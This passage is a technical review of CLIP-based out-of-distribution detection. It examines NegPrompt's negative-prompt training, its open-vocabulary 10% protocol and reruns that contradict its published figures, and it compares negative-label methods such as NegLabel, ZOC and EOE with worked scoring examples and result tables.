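In the first stage, Li and colleagues use CoOp to train a positive prompt, made of 16 vectors that all classes share, for 100 epochs. In the second stage, they freeze this prompt and train two copies of it as negative prompts. The paper gives the length of the second stage as 10 epochs in the main text but 15 in the appendix.

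Each negative prompt can be combined with any class name. With 1,000 ID classes and two negative prompts, the text encoder produces 1,000 positive and 2,000 negative text features. Here k is the number of ID classes and p is the number of negative prompts. P_j is the positive feature of class j, and N_{l,j} is the feature the encoder produces from negative prompt l and the name of class j.

The first loss, negative-image separation, compares an ID image with all the negative features and turns the similarities into softmax shares F₁(x), …, F_{kp}(x). It then asks for equal shares:

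$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NIS}} = -\frac{1}{kp}\sum_{m=1}^{kp}\log F_m(x)$$

averaged over the training images. With two negative features, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.20, and equal shares give the minimum, 0.69.

This loss penalises a negative feature that matches an image better than the other negative features do. Li and colleagues say that it pushes the negative features away from ID images, but it does so only indirectly, because equal shares can come from similarities that are all high or all low. At the start of the second stage, the negative prompts are copies of the positive one, so the negative feature for "beagle" matches beagles especially well. Training removes this difference, so that a picture of a beagle is no more similar to "not a beagle" than to "not a violin".

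The second loss, negative-positive distance, keeps each negative feature fairly close to the positive feature of the same class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPD}} = -\frac{1}{kp}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{l=1}^{p}\text{sim}(N_{l,j},P_j)$$

Here sim is cosine similarity. Without this loss, the negative features could drift so far that neither ID nor OOD images would match them. The third loss, negative-negative distance, makes the negative features of one class differ from each other:

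$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NND}} = \frac{1}{kp(p-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{l=1}^{p}\sum_{m\neq l}\text{sim}(N_{l,j},N_{m,j})$$

The total loss is L_NIS + 0.1 L_NPD + 0.05 L_NND. Dropping L_NPD raises average FPR95 on the conventional sets from 23.01% to 27.06%, and dropping L_NND raises it to 26.53%.

For detection, NegPrompt extends MCM by adding the negative features to the denominator:

$$S(x)=\max_i\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(P_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\text{sim}(P_j,f)/\tau)+\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\exp(\text{sim}(N_{l,j},f)/\tau)}$$

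where f is the image feature. Consider a list of two classes with one negative prompt and τ = 0.01:

| Image | Positive similarities | Negative similarities | MCM | NegPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.21 | 0.9997 | 0.993 |
| OOD | 0.27, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.23 | 0.993 | 0.267 |

MCM gives both images almost the same score, because each image matches one ID name clearly better than the other. NegPrompt separates them, because the OOD image matches a negative feature slightly better than any positive one.

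The denominator is the same for every class, so adding to it cannot change which class scores highest. NegPrompt therefore has the same ID accuracy as CoOp, 72.1%. LoCoOp reaches 71.7% and MCM 67.0% in the same comparison.

Learning the positive and negative prompts at the same time fails badly. When Li and colleagues tried this with the version of NegPrompt that trains on images of only 10% of the classes, average FPR95 rose from 25.86% to 90.07%. The negative prompts need a stable positive prompt to stay close to.

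### NegPrompt's closed-vocabulary results

NegPrompt, trained on 16 images for each of the 1,000 classes, averages 94.81% AUROC and 23.01% FPR95 on the four conventional sets. In the same table, LoCoOp averages 93.52% and 28.66%, and CLIPN averages 93.10% and 31.10%.

On the four splits of ImageNet-1K that Li and colleagues call hard, NegPrompt averages 97.96% and 8.18%. Energy, computed with CLIP, averages 97.02% and 11.68%, and CLIPN 96.50% and 13.53%. The individual splits show where the differences arise:

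| FPR95 (%) | Split-1, dogs | Split-2, hunting dogs | Split-3, mixed | Split-4, first 100 classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 9.17 | 56.40 | 33.05 | 4.73 | 25.83 |
| CLIPN | 2.07 | 10.55 | 36.85 | 4.68 | 13.53 |
| Energy | 0.46 | 8.40 | 35.02 | 2.83 | 11.68 |
| NegPrompt | 0.62 | 7.60 | 22.89 | 1.60 | 8.18 |

NegPrompt and energy are within 1.3 points of each other on three of the splits. Almost all of NegPrompt's lead comes from Split-3, where it is 12.13 points better. Split-3 takes many of its ID and OOD classes from the same broad groups, such as birds and furniture. Negative prompts may therefore help with mixed, partly related classes, but the evidence comes from only one choice of classes.

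MCM probably does poorly on Split-2 because its formula leaves out the overall level of similarity between an image and the class names. A hunting dog resembles all 30 names on the list, so no single name stands out much, and MCM gives it a low score. Energy keeps the overall level, which is high for a dog and lower for a zebra. Energy loses this advantage with the full ImageNet-1K list, where its FPR95 on the conventional sets is 54.80%, worse than MCM's 42.74%.

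Every method in the table does better on the "hard" splits than on the conventional far OOD sets. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the splits having far fewer ID classes, about 99 on average instead of 1,000. The averages from the two tests therefore don't show whether near OOD images are easier than far ones.

MCM does worst on Split-2, which has the fewest ID classes, so class count isn't the only reason. The unknowns in Split-1, and most of those in Split-4, are also far from the ID classes. In addition, contamination raises the measured error on the conventional sets, especially Places.

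A later rerun casts doubt on the size of NegPrompt's advantage. Sayem and Ibrahim measured an average AUROC of 90.32% and an FPR95 of 37.59% for NegPrompt on the conventional sets. That FPR95 is nearly 15 points worse than the published one, while their three runs varied by only about 1.2 points. In their comparison, NegPrompt is no better than CoOp, which has an AUROC of 91.81% and an FPR95 of 37.27%.

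The cause of the disagreement is unclear, though different weights or training settings could both contribute. Li and colleagues used CLIP weights trained on LAION-2B, while Sayem and Ibrahim specify only a pretrained CLIP with the same architecture. The published lead over CoOp and LoCoOp is uncertain until someone runs the competing methods from the same weights.

### Newer prompt methods and near OOD images

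Sayem and Ibrahim's own method, SubCoOp, builds on LoCoOp's division of a training image into relevant and irrelevant regions. The learned prompt vectors span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. Training pushes the features of relevant regions into this subspace and those of irrelevant regions out of it. If a feature of length 5 has a part of length 4 inside the subspace and a part of length 3 outside, the penalty is 3/5 for a relevant region and 4/5 for an irrelevant one.

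SubCoOp reaches an average AUROC of 94.07% and an FPR95 of 25.47% on the conventional sets. SCT, the strongest other prompt method in the main comparison, has 93.16% and 28.23%. SCT resembles LoCoOp but adjusts the weight of its two losses to the model's confidence. For hard detection, Sayem and Ibrahim use the small class lists of Ming and colleagues:

| FPR95 (%) | SCT | SubCoOp |
|---|---|---|
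| ImageNet-10 as ID, ImageNet-20 as OOD | 14.71 | 12.63 |
| ImageNet-20 as ID, ImageNet-10 as OOD | 10.02 | 9.15 |
| ImageNet-100 as ID, ImageNet-10 as OOD | 46.05 | 44.34 |
| ImageNet-100 as ID, ImageNet-20 as OOD | 58.53 | 57.17 |

SubCoOp improves on SCT by 0.9 to 2.1 points each time. But in the original experiments by Ming and colleagues, MCM, which uses no training images, had an FPR95 of 5.00% on the first pairing, far better than either prompt method. On the second pairing, MCM's 12.91% is worse than both. Leaving out the untrained baseline can hide a case where learning the prompt makes detection worse.

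Another recent method, from *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025), gets a much lower error on the conventional sets by changing its detector during the test. It starts with one image per ID class and cuts each into 256 random pieces. It collects pieces that match the ID names poorly, then searches WordNet for words that fit these pieces but not the ID classes. During the test, whenever an image's score falls in a certain range, the method adds the four WordNet words closest to that image to its list of negative texts.

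The average FPR95 is 18.35% with one training image per class and 18.42% with four, so the extra ID images don't help. These results aren't directly comparable with those of fixed detectors, because the method learns from the test images as they arrive. Han and colleagues also choose the score range separately for each OOD set, such as 0.5 to 0.6 for iNaturalist and 0.2 to 0.3 for SUN. In deployment, there would be no way to tell which range suits the next unknown image.

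These two papers take their hard tests from ImageNet-10, ImageNet-20 and ImageNet-100, not from NINCO, SSB-hard or Fi-ImageNet-1K. LoCoOp lost its advantage over MCM on the larger ImageNet-X test of Noda and colleagues, so gains on the conventional sets may not carry over. A tester could check this by running MCM, CoOp and the newer methods on NINCO from the same CLIP weights, scoring each one with both MCM and GL-MCM.

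## Open-vocabulary tests: known classes given only by name

Users may not have images of every ID class. For example, a museum's catalogue may name 1,000 kinds of object when the museum has labeled photographs of only 100. Li and colleagues' open-vocabulary test of NegPrompt covers this situation. The detector must accept images from both trained classes, for which it has training images, and name-only classes, for which it has only the names.

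The restriction applies to the learned prompts and not to CLIP's own pretraining.

### The 10% protocol

The test has four steps:

1. Take the list of ID classes in order and make the first 10% the trained classes.
2. Train on 16 images of each. NegPrompt learns its positive prompt and then its two negative prompts from these images alone.
3. Insert the names of the other 90% into the learned prompts, so that every ID class has one positive and two negative text features.
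4. Test on the images of all ID classes, trained and name-only, together with the OOD images.

Li and colleagues ran this on the full ImageNet-1K list, with the four conventional sets as OOD, and on their four hard splits. They don't give the number of trained classes for each split, but it follows from the 10% rule, apart from rounding:

| ID list | ID classes | Trained classes | Training images | Name-only classes |
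|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 100 | 1,600 | 900 |
| Split-1, dogs | 116 | about 12 | about 192 | about 104 |
| Split-2, hunting dogs | 30 | 3 | 48 | 27 |
| Split-3, mixed | 151 | about 15 | about 240 | about 136 |
| Split-4, first 100 classes | 100 | 10 | 160 | 90 |

The hard splits provide very little training data. On Split-2, NegPrompt trains on 48 photographs of three dog breeds and must then accept 27 other breeds and reject zebras, bears and toy dogs.

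If the class lists follow the usual WordNet order, taking the first classes also makes the training images very uniform. For ImageNet-1K, the trained classes would be the 100 ID classes of Split-4, which include no mammals, vehicles, furniture or food. For Split-4, they would be seven fish, a cock, a hen and an ostrich, and for Split-2, they would be mostly hounds.

### Why a learned prompt can work for new names

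NegPrompt can take new class names because the learned vectors in its three prompts, 24,576 numbers in all, are the same for every class. Only the name changes from class to class, so a user can replace "beagle" with "violin" and run the text encoder again.

Not every method with negative prompts allows this. Miyai and colleagues contrast NegPrompt with LSN, a method from about the same time that learns separate negative prompts for each class. A prompt that LSN learned for beagles is not meant for violins, so a class given only by name would have no negative prompt.

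Transfer works if the vectors learn something that holds for most classes. The positive prompt might learn what ImageNet photographs generally look like, and the negative prompts might learn a general change from "a beagle" to "not a beagle". CLIP's text encoder then has to apply the same change to class names that weren't in this training.

On Split-2, NegPrompt's losses compare images of three breeds with six negative text features. At test time there are 60 negative features, and 54 of them come from names not used in training. The negative feature for one of these names may match pictures of its own class, since nothing in the training guarantees that it won't.

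The earlier worked example of NegPrompt's score shows how much this could lower an ID image's score. The ID image in that example scores 0.993, but it would score 0.731 if its similarity with the negative feature of its own class were 0.29 instead of 0.25. At the start of the second training stage, the negative prompts are copies of the positive one, so this similarity is 0.30 and the score is about 0.5. Training has to create a gap between the image's similarities with the positive and negative features, and it can do so only indirectly for a class known only by name.

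When some ID images get low scores, the tester has to lower the threshold λ to keep accepting 95% of all ID images, and more OOD images then pass.

The vectors may also fit the trained classes too closely. A prompt that is good at telling three hounds apart may be worse than "a photo of a" for a terrier. LoCoOp has a further difficulty because it finds background regions by how low the correct class ranks among the names, and training with three names leaves only three possible ranks.

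The wording of the names also matters. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that detectors based on vision-language models are robust to image noise but highly sensitive to prompt phrasing. They studied written prompts, so the result is only indirect evidence about learned ones. Even so, a class given only by name has no training images to offset a poorly chosen name.

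### Results with a tenth of the classes

The table compares training on all ID classes with training on 10% of them, using 16 images per trained class in both cases.

| FPR95 (%) | CoOp, all | CoOp, 10% | LoCoOp, all | LoCoOp, 10% | NegPrompt, all | NegPrompt, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional sets, average | 38.94 | 45.28 | 28.66 | 37.09 | 23.01 | 25.86 |
| Split-1 | 6.78 | 12.22 | 6.29 | 9.23 | 0.62 | 1.36 |
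| Split-2 | 50.76 | 74.62 | 61.09 | 52.18 | 7.60 | 19.89 |
| Split-3 | 33.89 | 46.00 | 27.79 | 59.93 | 22.89 | 26.92 |
| Split-4 | 5.11 | 16.60 | 41.44 | 48.72 | 1.60 | 5.24 |
| Hard splits, average | 24.14 | 37.36 | 34.15 | 42.52 | 8.18 | 13.36 |

Two of the figures for full training are unreliable. Li and colleagues print 51.68% as CoOp's average on the conventional sets, but its four results average 38.94%. The printed number would make CoOp appear to improve when it loses 90% of its classes. LoCoOp's FPR95 of 41.44% on Split-4 is inconsistent with the AUROC of 98.83% in the same table, because an FPR95 that high limits AUROC to 97.93%. LoCoOp may therefore lose more on the hard splits than the table shows.

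NegPrompt's performance drops the least. Its FPR95 rises by 2.85 percentage points on the conventional sets and by 5.18 on the hard splits, and it still performs much better than the other two methods.

About 59% of the increase in the hard average comes from Split-2, where NegPrompt's FPR95 rises from 7.60% to 19.89%. It accepts about 547 of the 2,750 unknown animals as known, instead of 209. Split-2 also has the fewest training images, so it's unclear whether the cause is the small number of breeds or the small number of photographs.

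LoCoOp's results are erratic. On Split-2, it does better with three breeds than with all 30, while on Split-3 its error more than doubles. These swings suggest that the choice of trained classes, or chance, strongly affects its results.

Li and colleagues also varied NegPrompt's design, apparently in the 10% setting, since the reference row of that experiment has the same FPR95 of 25.86%. With one negative prompt instead of two, average FPR95 on the conventional sets was 27.46%. Changing the image encoder made a much bigger difference. FPR95 was 27.56% with the transformer ViT-B/32, but 50.35% with ResNet-101 and 57.19% with ResNet-50, so good transfer with one version of CLIP does not guarantee good transfer with another.

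### Compared with methods that need no ID images

CoOp and LoCoOp are natural rivals for NegPrompt, but they aren't the only options for someone with few images. MCM and CLIPN use no ID images at all, so for them every ID class is name-only and the 10% protocol changes nothing. Their ordinary results belong in the comparison:

| FPR95 (%) | Split-1 | Split-2 | Split-3 | Split-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
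| NegPrompt, 10% | 1.36 | 19.89 | 26.92 | 5.24 | 13.36 |
| MCM | 9.17 | 56.40 | 33.05 | 4.73 | 25.83 |
| CLIPN | 2.07 | 10.55 | 36.85 | 4.68 | 13.53 |
| MaxLogit | 0.49 | 8.69 | 34.34 | 2.66 | 11.55 |
| Energy | 0.46 | 8.40 | 35.02 | 2.83 | 11.68 |

When trained on labeled images of 10% of the classes, CoOp (37.36%) and LoCoOp (42.52%) are both worse at detection on average than MCM, which uses no training or labeled images.

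NegPrompt has about half of MCM's average error, but it only ties with CLIPN. NegPrompt's FPR95 is 0.17 points lower, while CLIPN's AUROC is 0.04 points higher. CLIPN also needs extra training, but a user can download the trained model and supply the class names.

Energy and MaxLogit (the maximum logit score) have lower averages than NegPrompt and beat it on every split except Split-3. Whether this comparison is fair depends on where their logits came from. If the logits are CLIP's similarities between the image and the class names, neither score needs ID images. If they come from a classifier trained on CLIP's image features, it would have needed images of every ID class, including those withheld from NegPrompt.

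The NegPrompt paper says only that these scores were adapted to CLIP's image encoder. It lists them as post-hoc methods, together with ODIN, an older score based on softmax probabilities. Other papers suggest that this group mixes the two ways of running a detector. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and Genest, 2025) gives the same four FPR95 values for ODIN but lists it as fully supervised. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) puts both ODIN and energy under methods fine-tuned on ID data. But its energy figures differ from those in the NegPrompt paper (29.75% against 64.98% on iNaturalist), so they don't show how energy was run for the NegPrompt paper.

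The MaxLogit figures don't settle the question either. Ming and colleagues used the highest similarity with any class name as the score and got an average FPR95 of 69.08% on the conventional sets, compared with 52.49% for MaxLogit in the NegPrompt paper. Either a trained classifier or different CLIP weights could explain the gap. Anyone with the weights NegPrompt used can check by computing the highest similarity for each image in the four splits, which takes no training.

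The benefit of partial training on the hard splits is therefore uncertain. With it, NegPrompt clearly beats MCM but scores almost the same as CLIPN. If energy and MaxLogit used only class names, partial training still left NegPrompt 1.7 to 1.8 points behind them. NegPrompt beats all four alternatives only on Split-3, by at least 6.1 points. Split-3 is also the only split with ID classes from many different groups.

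NegPrompt's published gain is clearer on the conventional sets, where its average FPR95 is 25.86%, compared with 31.10% for CLIPN, 42.74% for MCM, 52.49% for MaxLogit and 54.80% for energy. About 79% of its lead over CLIPN comes from iNaturalist's plant photographs, where its FPR95 is 7.48% and CLIPN's is 23.94%. NegPrompt is slightly worse than CLIPN on SUN.

A better untrained score is also a stronger baseline for the other prompt methods. In the comparison by Fang and colleagues, GL-MCM averages 35.59% on the conventional sets without any training, lower than either CoOp or LoCoOp with a tenth of the classes.

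### Can the published figures be relied on?

Sayem and Ibrahim reran NegPrompt with all classes and got an FPR95 of 37.59% on the conventional sets, compared with the published 23.01%. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a similar 37.34%, also with 16 images of every class. Both results are worse than the 25.86% published for training on a tenth of the classes. The small published loss of 2.85 points from using fewer classes is hard to interpret until someone reruns the 10% version under the same conditions.

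In the same study, NegPrompt has an FPR95 of 62.08% when trained on one image per class. MCM, which needs no training, averages 42.76% across its four results, although the table lists the average as 44.46%. NegPrompt can therefore apparently do worse than an untrained method even when it has seen every class. The study attributes such failures to overfitting, in which a model trained on very few images learns their peculiarities.

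A weakness of the 10% protocol is that it cuts the number of classes and the number of images at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Full training on ImageNet-1K uses 16,000 images, while the 10% version uses 1,600. With one image from each of the 1,000 classes, Fang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 44.91% for CoOp and 37.64% for LoCoOp. Li and colleagues report very close values, 45.28% and 37.09%, with 16 images from each of 100 classes. The two papers may differ in other ways, but the match suggests that much of the loss could come from having fewer images rather than from missing classes.

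### What the test leaves out

Li and colleagues average three runs with different random seeds, but every run trains on the same classes, the first 10% of a list. The spread between runs therefore doesn't measure how much the result depends on which classes have images. On Split-2 alone, there are 4,060 ways to choose three breeds from 30. Miyai and colleagues describe the trained classes as a random subset, which would be a better design but doesn't match the NegPrompt paper.

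The published code doesn't help to reconstruct the choice. *Official Implementation of ‘Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection’* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes one training command for the conventional sets and one for the hard splits, but none for the 10% setting.

Miyai and colleagues object that the test mixes trained and name-only classes, so that performance on the name-only classes is unclear. Arithmetic limits how serious this is. Every class has 50 test images, so on Split-2 the name-only classes supply 90% of the ID images. The pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

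$$A = 0.1\,A_{\text{trained}} + 0.9\,A_{\text{name-only}}$$

NegPrompt's pooled AUROC is 96.30%. Even if the trained breeds scored 100%, the name-only breeds would still have an AUROC of (96.30 − 10)/0.9, or 95.89%. Likewise, a threshold that accepts 95% of all ID images accepts at least 94.4% of the name-only ones. The pooled scores therefore describe the name-only classes quite well as a group.

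These results give much less information about the trained classes. The AUROC for those three breeds could be anywhere from 63% to 100%, so we don't know the difference between the two groups, which would measure transfer most directly. Pooled scores can also hide the rejection of a whole class. On Split-2, the threshold rejects 75 ID images, which could be all 50 images of one breed and 25 of another.

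Classification accuracy is available only for the full ImageNet-1K list. It is 71.9% when the prompts are learned from 100 classes and 72.1% when they are learned from all 1,000, a difference of about 100 images out of 50,000. Only the positive prompt affects which class is predicted, so this is good evidence that a positive prompt learned from 100 classes works for the other 900.

The comparison with MCM's 67.0% supports this too. If the name-only classes had gained nothing over MCM, the trained classes would have had to gain 49 points to produce the overall gain of 4.9. However, Li and colleagues don't say whether the 67.0% comes from the same CLIP weights, so a different model could account for part of the gain.

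The lack of accuracy figures for the hard splits matters more here than in closed training, because 27 of the 30 breeds in Split-2 are given only by name.

The threshold is also a practical problem, because the benchmark sets λ with images of all ID classes, while a user would have images of only the trained classes. If name-only images tend to score lower, a threshold that accepts 95% of the trained images might accept just 85% of the name-only ones. The system would then accept 86% of ID images overall, and the published FPR95 would apply to a different threshold, which the user could not find.

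### Later versions of the test

Very few later papers have used the 10% protocol. Miyai and colleagues said in 2024 that research on open-vocabulary OOD detection was still at an early stage. Most newer few-shot papers, including the one by Fang and colleagues, train on every ID class.

Miyai and colleagues proposed splitting the task into two versions. The in-class version keeps the original test, which mixes trained classes with classes given only by name, and they recommend comparing its results with those of methods trained on a few images of every class. The zero-shot version uses only the ID classes outside the training subset, so the right comparison is with methods like MCM. This version also matches how other fields use "open vocabulary", where the training and test classes don't overlap.

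The recommended zero-shot version uses the ImageNet hierarchy to keep the trained classes and the name-only classes apart in meaning. Splitting the classes by index order does this only roughly. For example, it puts goose among the trained classes and black swan among the name-only ones, so a tester would need to move or drop such closely related classes.

Some newer tests look similar to the 10% protocol but measure a different ability. *ΔEnergy* (2025) randomly splits the ImageNet-1K classes into 40% closed-set and 60% open-set. Its detector has to separate images of the open-set classes from unusual-looking images of the closed-set ones. In the 10% protocol, the classes without training images are ID, so the detector has to accept them.

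*Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) comes closer to testing transfer. It trains a model on four images of each ImageNet-1K class and then applies it to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four fine-grained datasets. The classes in each fine-grained dataset are randomly split in half between ID and OOD, which makes the test hard and the class names new. But training covers 1,000 varied classes instead of 100 similar ones, and some "unseen" classes contain things the model was trained on under other names. For example, CIFAR-10 has a "dog" class, and ImageNet-1K has more than 100 dog breeds.

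### A fuller report

The test would be more informative if it were run on several random sets of trained classes, perhaps five, with each list published. The mean across sets would show typical performance, and the spread would show how much the choice of classes matters. Including the first 10% of classes in index order as another set would allow comparison with the published results.

The tester can separate the effect of missing classes from that of missing images by also testing with the same number of images spread over all the classes. On Split-2, the tester would compare 16 images of each of three breeds with 48 images spread over all 30 breeds, one or two per breed. MCM, energy and MaxLogit, computed from the class names with the same CLIP weights, provide a baseline that uses no images.

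Each run should then give separate results for trained and name-only classes, at one common threshold. The numbers in this example for Split-2 are invented:

| ID classes | Test images | Accepted | Accepted and correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trained breeds | 150 | 147 (98.0%) | 132 (88.0%) |
| 27 name-only breeds | 1,350 | 1,278 (94.7%) | 945 (70.0%) |
| All | 1,500 | 1,425 (95.0%) | 1,077 (71.8%) |

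Acceptance rates differ by only 3.3 points here, while the rates of correct naming differ by 18. The pooled FPR95 alone does not show this. Recomputing the table with λ set on separate images of the trained breeds would show how many name-only images a user would lose. Both versions of the table should also report FPR95 for the OOD images.

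## Giving a vision-language model names for unknown classes

In the 10% protocol, the extra names belong to ID classes, and the detector has to accept images that match them. The tester can also add names from outside the ID list, called negative labels, to help the detector reject unknown images that match them. If the ID list has "violin" but not "viola", a photograph of a viola will match "violin" well, and MCM will probably accept it. With "viola" as a negative label, the photograph has a better match and the detector can reject it.

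Adding negative labels does not change the task, because whether an image is OOD still depends only on the list of ID classes. The labels are ordinary words that a person can read and correct, unlike the vectors NegPrompt learns.

The hard part is deciding which names to add. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) sorts detectors partly by whether the OOD texts are known. A 2025 analysis by Lee and colleagues describes using a very general phrase, such as "an unrelated object". Most methods use specific names but differ in what they assume about the unknown images.

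### Names from the user or from the image

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave CLIP two lists of candidate labels, one for the ID classes and one for the OOD classes. They applied softmax across both lists and used the total probability of the ID names as the detection score.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small images. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, adding the OOD names to the ID names raised AUROC from 69.49% to 94.68%. With the roles swapped, it rose from 89.17% to the same 94.68%. The two final figures must be equal because the ID and OOD shares add up to one, so swapping the lists only reverses the order of the scores.

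The added label doesn't need to be an exact class name. With CIFAR-100 as ID and photographs of house numbers as OOD, adding the word "number" raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

Fort and colleagues assume that the user knows what the unknown images will show but has no pictures of it. This can be realistic, since the owner of a wildlife camera may know that hikers and cars will pass by. Ming and colleagues object that a list of unknown classes is usually unavailable, and designed MCM to work without one. They also point out that a softmax share is not necessarily the probability that an image is OOD.

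*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021) introduces ZOC, which doesn't require the user to list names for unknown classes. A text decoder, trained on top of CLIP's image encoder, generates candidate labels for each test image, and the OOD score sums these labels' contributions. If the unknown class is guacamole, for example, the decoder may produce words that fit the picture better than any ID name. ZOC therefore depends on the decoder's ability to describe objects that aren't on the ID list.

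Ming and colleagues object that nothing prevents the generated labels from overlapping with the ID names. If "beagle" is an ID name and the decoder writes "hound" for a picture of a beagle, "hound" takes some of the softmax probability and the ID image looks unknown. Deleting exact copies of the ID names would not prevent this.

ZOC has done poorly with large class lists. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that its average FPR95 on the four conventional sets was 85.19% with ImageNet-1K as ID, against 43.93% for MCM. Ming and colleagues built their own version of ZOC with a stronger decoder and a filter, and MCM still beat it on every OOD set with ImageNet-20 as ID. Developers of rival methods made both comparisons, but Ding and Pang also call ZOC's text generator unreliable on ImageNet-1K.

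### NegLabel: thousands of distant words

Jiang and colleagues don't try to predict the unknown classes. Their method, NegLabel, adds a large number of words that are far from the ID names. It assumes that OOD images will match these words better than ID images do, even if none of the words is the correct name. The selection has four steps:

1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet as candidates.
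2. Compute the cosine similarity between the text vectors of each candidate and each ID name.
3. For each candidate, rank the ID names from closest to farthest and take the similarity 5% of the way down the ranking. With 1,000 ID names, this is roughly the 50th closest.
4. Keep the 10,000 candidates for which this similarity is lowest.

The third step skips the closest ID names so that a single unusual name can't rule out a useful candidate. But a synonym of an ID name can then pass this step if it is far from most of the other names. Skipping the closest names makes little difference on the conventional sets, where using the closest name instead raises average FPR95 from 25.40% to 26.81%.

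Let s₁, …, s_K be an image's similarities with the K ID names and n₁, …, n_M its similarities with the M negative labels. The score is the ID names' share of the total:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(s_i/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp(n_j/\tau)}$$

This has the same form as the score of Fort and colleagues. Take the image from the first MCM example, with ID similarities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22 and a temperature of 0.01. After division by exp(30), its ID terms add up to 1.0028. The table adds a single negative label:

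| Similarity with the negative label | Its term after the division | NegLabel score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 0.295 | 0.607 | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 0.31 | 2.718 | 0.27 |

MCM gives this image 0.997 in every row because it ignores negative labels. The third row shows the effect of an overlap between ID names and negative labels. If "cougar" is an ID name and "puma" is a negative label, a perfect picture of the animal may match both equally well and score only 0.50.

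Many weak matches can also lower the score. If 10,000 negative labels each had a similarity of 0.20 with the same image, their terms would total 0.454 and lower the score to 0.69. NegLabel therefore divides its labels into 100 groups of 100, computes a score for each group, and averages the scores. If an ID image matches one negative label at 0.31, only that label's group score drops to about 0.27, and the average stays near 0.99.

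Grouping weakens correct matches in the same way. An OOD image that matches its own name but no other negative label also keeps a high average, so the method works best when an unknown image matches many negative labels. On the conventional sets, grouping lowers average FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%.

### Why the words can help without being correct

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified detector that only counts how many of M negative labels an image matches. An ID image matches any given label with probability p₁, and an OOD image does so with probability p₂. If the matches are independent, the counts follow binomial distributions with means Mp₁ and Mp₂.

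Suppose an ID image has a 1% chance of matching each label (p₁) and an OOD image has a 5% chance (p₂). With 100 labels, a detector that accepts images with at most three matches accepts about 98% of ID images and 26% of OOD images. With 1,000 labels, ID images average 10 matches and OOD images average 50, so raising the limit to 20 matches lets the detector accept nearly all ID images and almost no OOD images. In this model, adding labels always helps if p₂ is larger than p₁.

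A list of real words stops meeting these conditions as it grows, because it takes in words closer to the ID names and many new words repeat the meaning of earlier ones. Average FPR95 falls from 36.14% with 1,000 labels to 25.40% with 10,000, then rises to 31.67% with 50,000.

Very distant words are not useful either. With only the 100 farthest words, FPR95 is 99.24%, compared with 45.00% for 100 random words. Jiang and colleagues explain that the farthest words are far from both ID and OOD images.

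Summing over ID names in the numerator also prevents confusion between ID classes from lowering the NegLabel score. The earlier image with similarities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10 fits two ID names about equally well, so its MCM score is only 0.731 at a temperature of 0.01. With one negative label at a similarity of 0.25, its NegLabel score is 0.995.

Jiang and colleagues use this to explain why NegLabel is more robust than MCM to unusual-looking ID images. When the ID set is ImageNet-R, which contains artwork and other renderings, FPR95 on the conventional OOD sets averages 20.63% for NegLabel and 76.72% for MCM. However, in a test on ordinary ImageNet-1K images without grouping, replacing the sum with its largest term improved FPR95 from 28.19% to 27.48% but lowered AUROC from 93.76% to 93.46%.

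### Where NegLabel's gain comes from

The main comparison uses CLIP-B/16 with the full ImageNet-1K list as ID:

| FPR95 (%) | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.20 | 38.80 | 46.20 | 58.50 | 43.93 |
| CLIPN | 23.94 | 26.17 | 33.45 | 40.83 | 31.10 |
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |

NegLabel clearly beats MCM on all four sets. Its lead over CLIPN comes almost entirely from iNaturalist. On the other three sets, NegLabel averages 33.2% and CLIPN 33.5%. NegLabel probably does so well on iNaturalist because WordNet has many plant names while ImageNet-1K has few plant classes, so the selected words describe these images unusually well.

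NegLabel also improves on MCM in the small hard tests. FPR95 falls from 13.04% to 4.60% with ImageNet-20 as ID and ImageNet-10 as OOD, and from 60.00% to 40.20% with ImageNet-100 as ID and ImageNet-10 as OOD.

A list of distant words can still leave a gap around the ID classes. To address this, Ding and Pang group a large set of outlier names into clusters, average the text vectors in each cluster, and drop the averages closest to ID names. They then mix some of the remaining averages with ID vectors to create points in between. These points don't correspond to actual words, so nobody can check directly whether one of them describes an ID class.

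### Asking a language model for names

A language model can suggest unknown classes that resemble the known ones. EOE (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) prompts a language model with the complete ID list to generate categories that might appear as outliers. The method assumes that these categories will be similar to the unknowns that turn up. Its score adds a penalty term to the NegLabel formula, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found that changing the weight of this term moved FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K by only one or two points.

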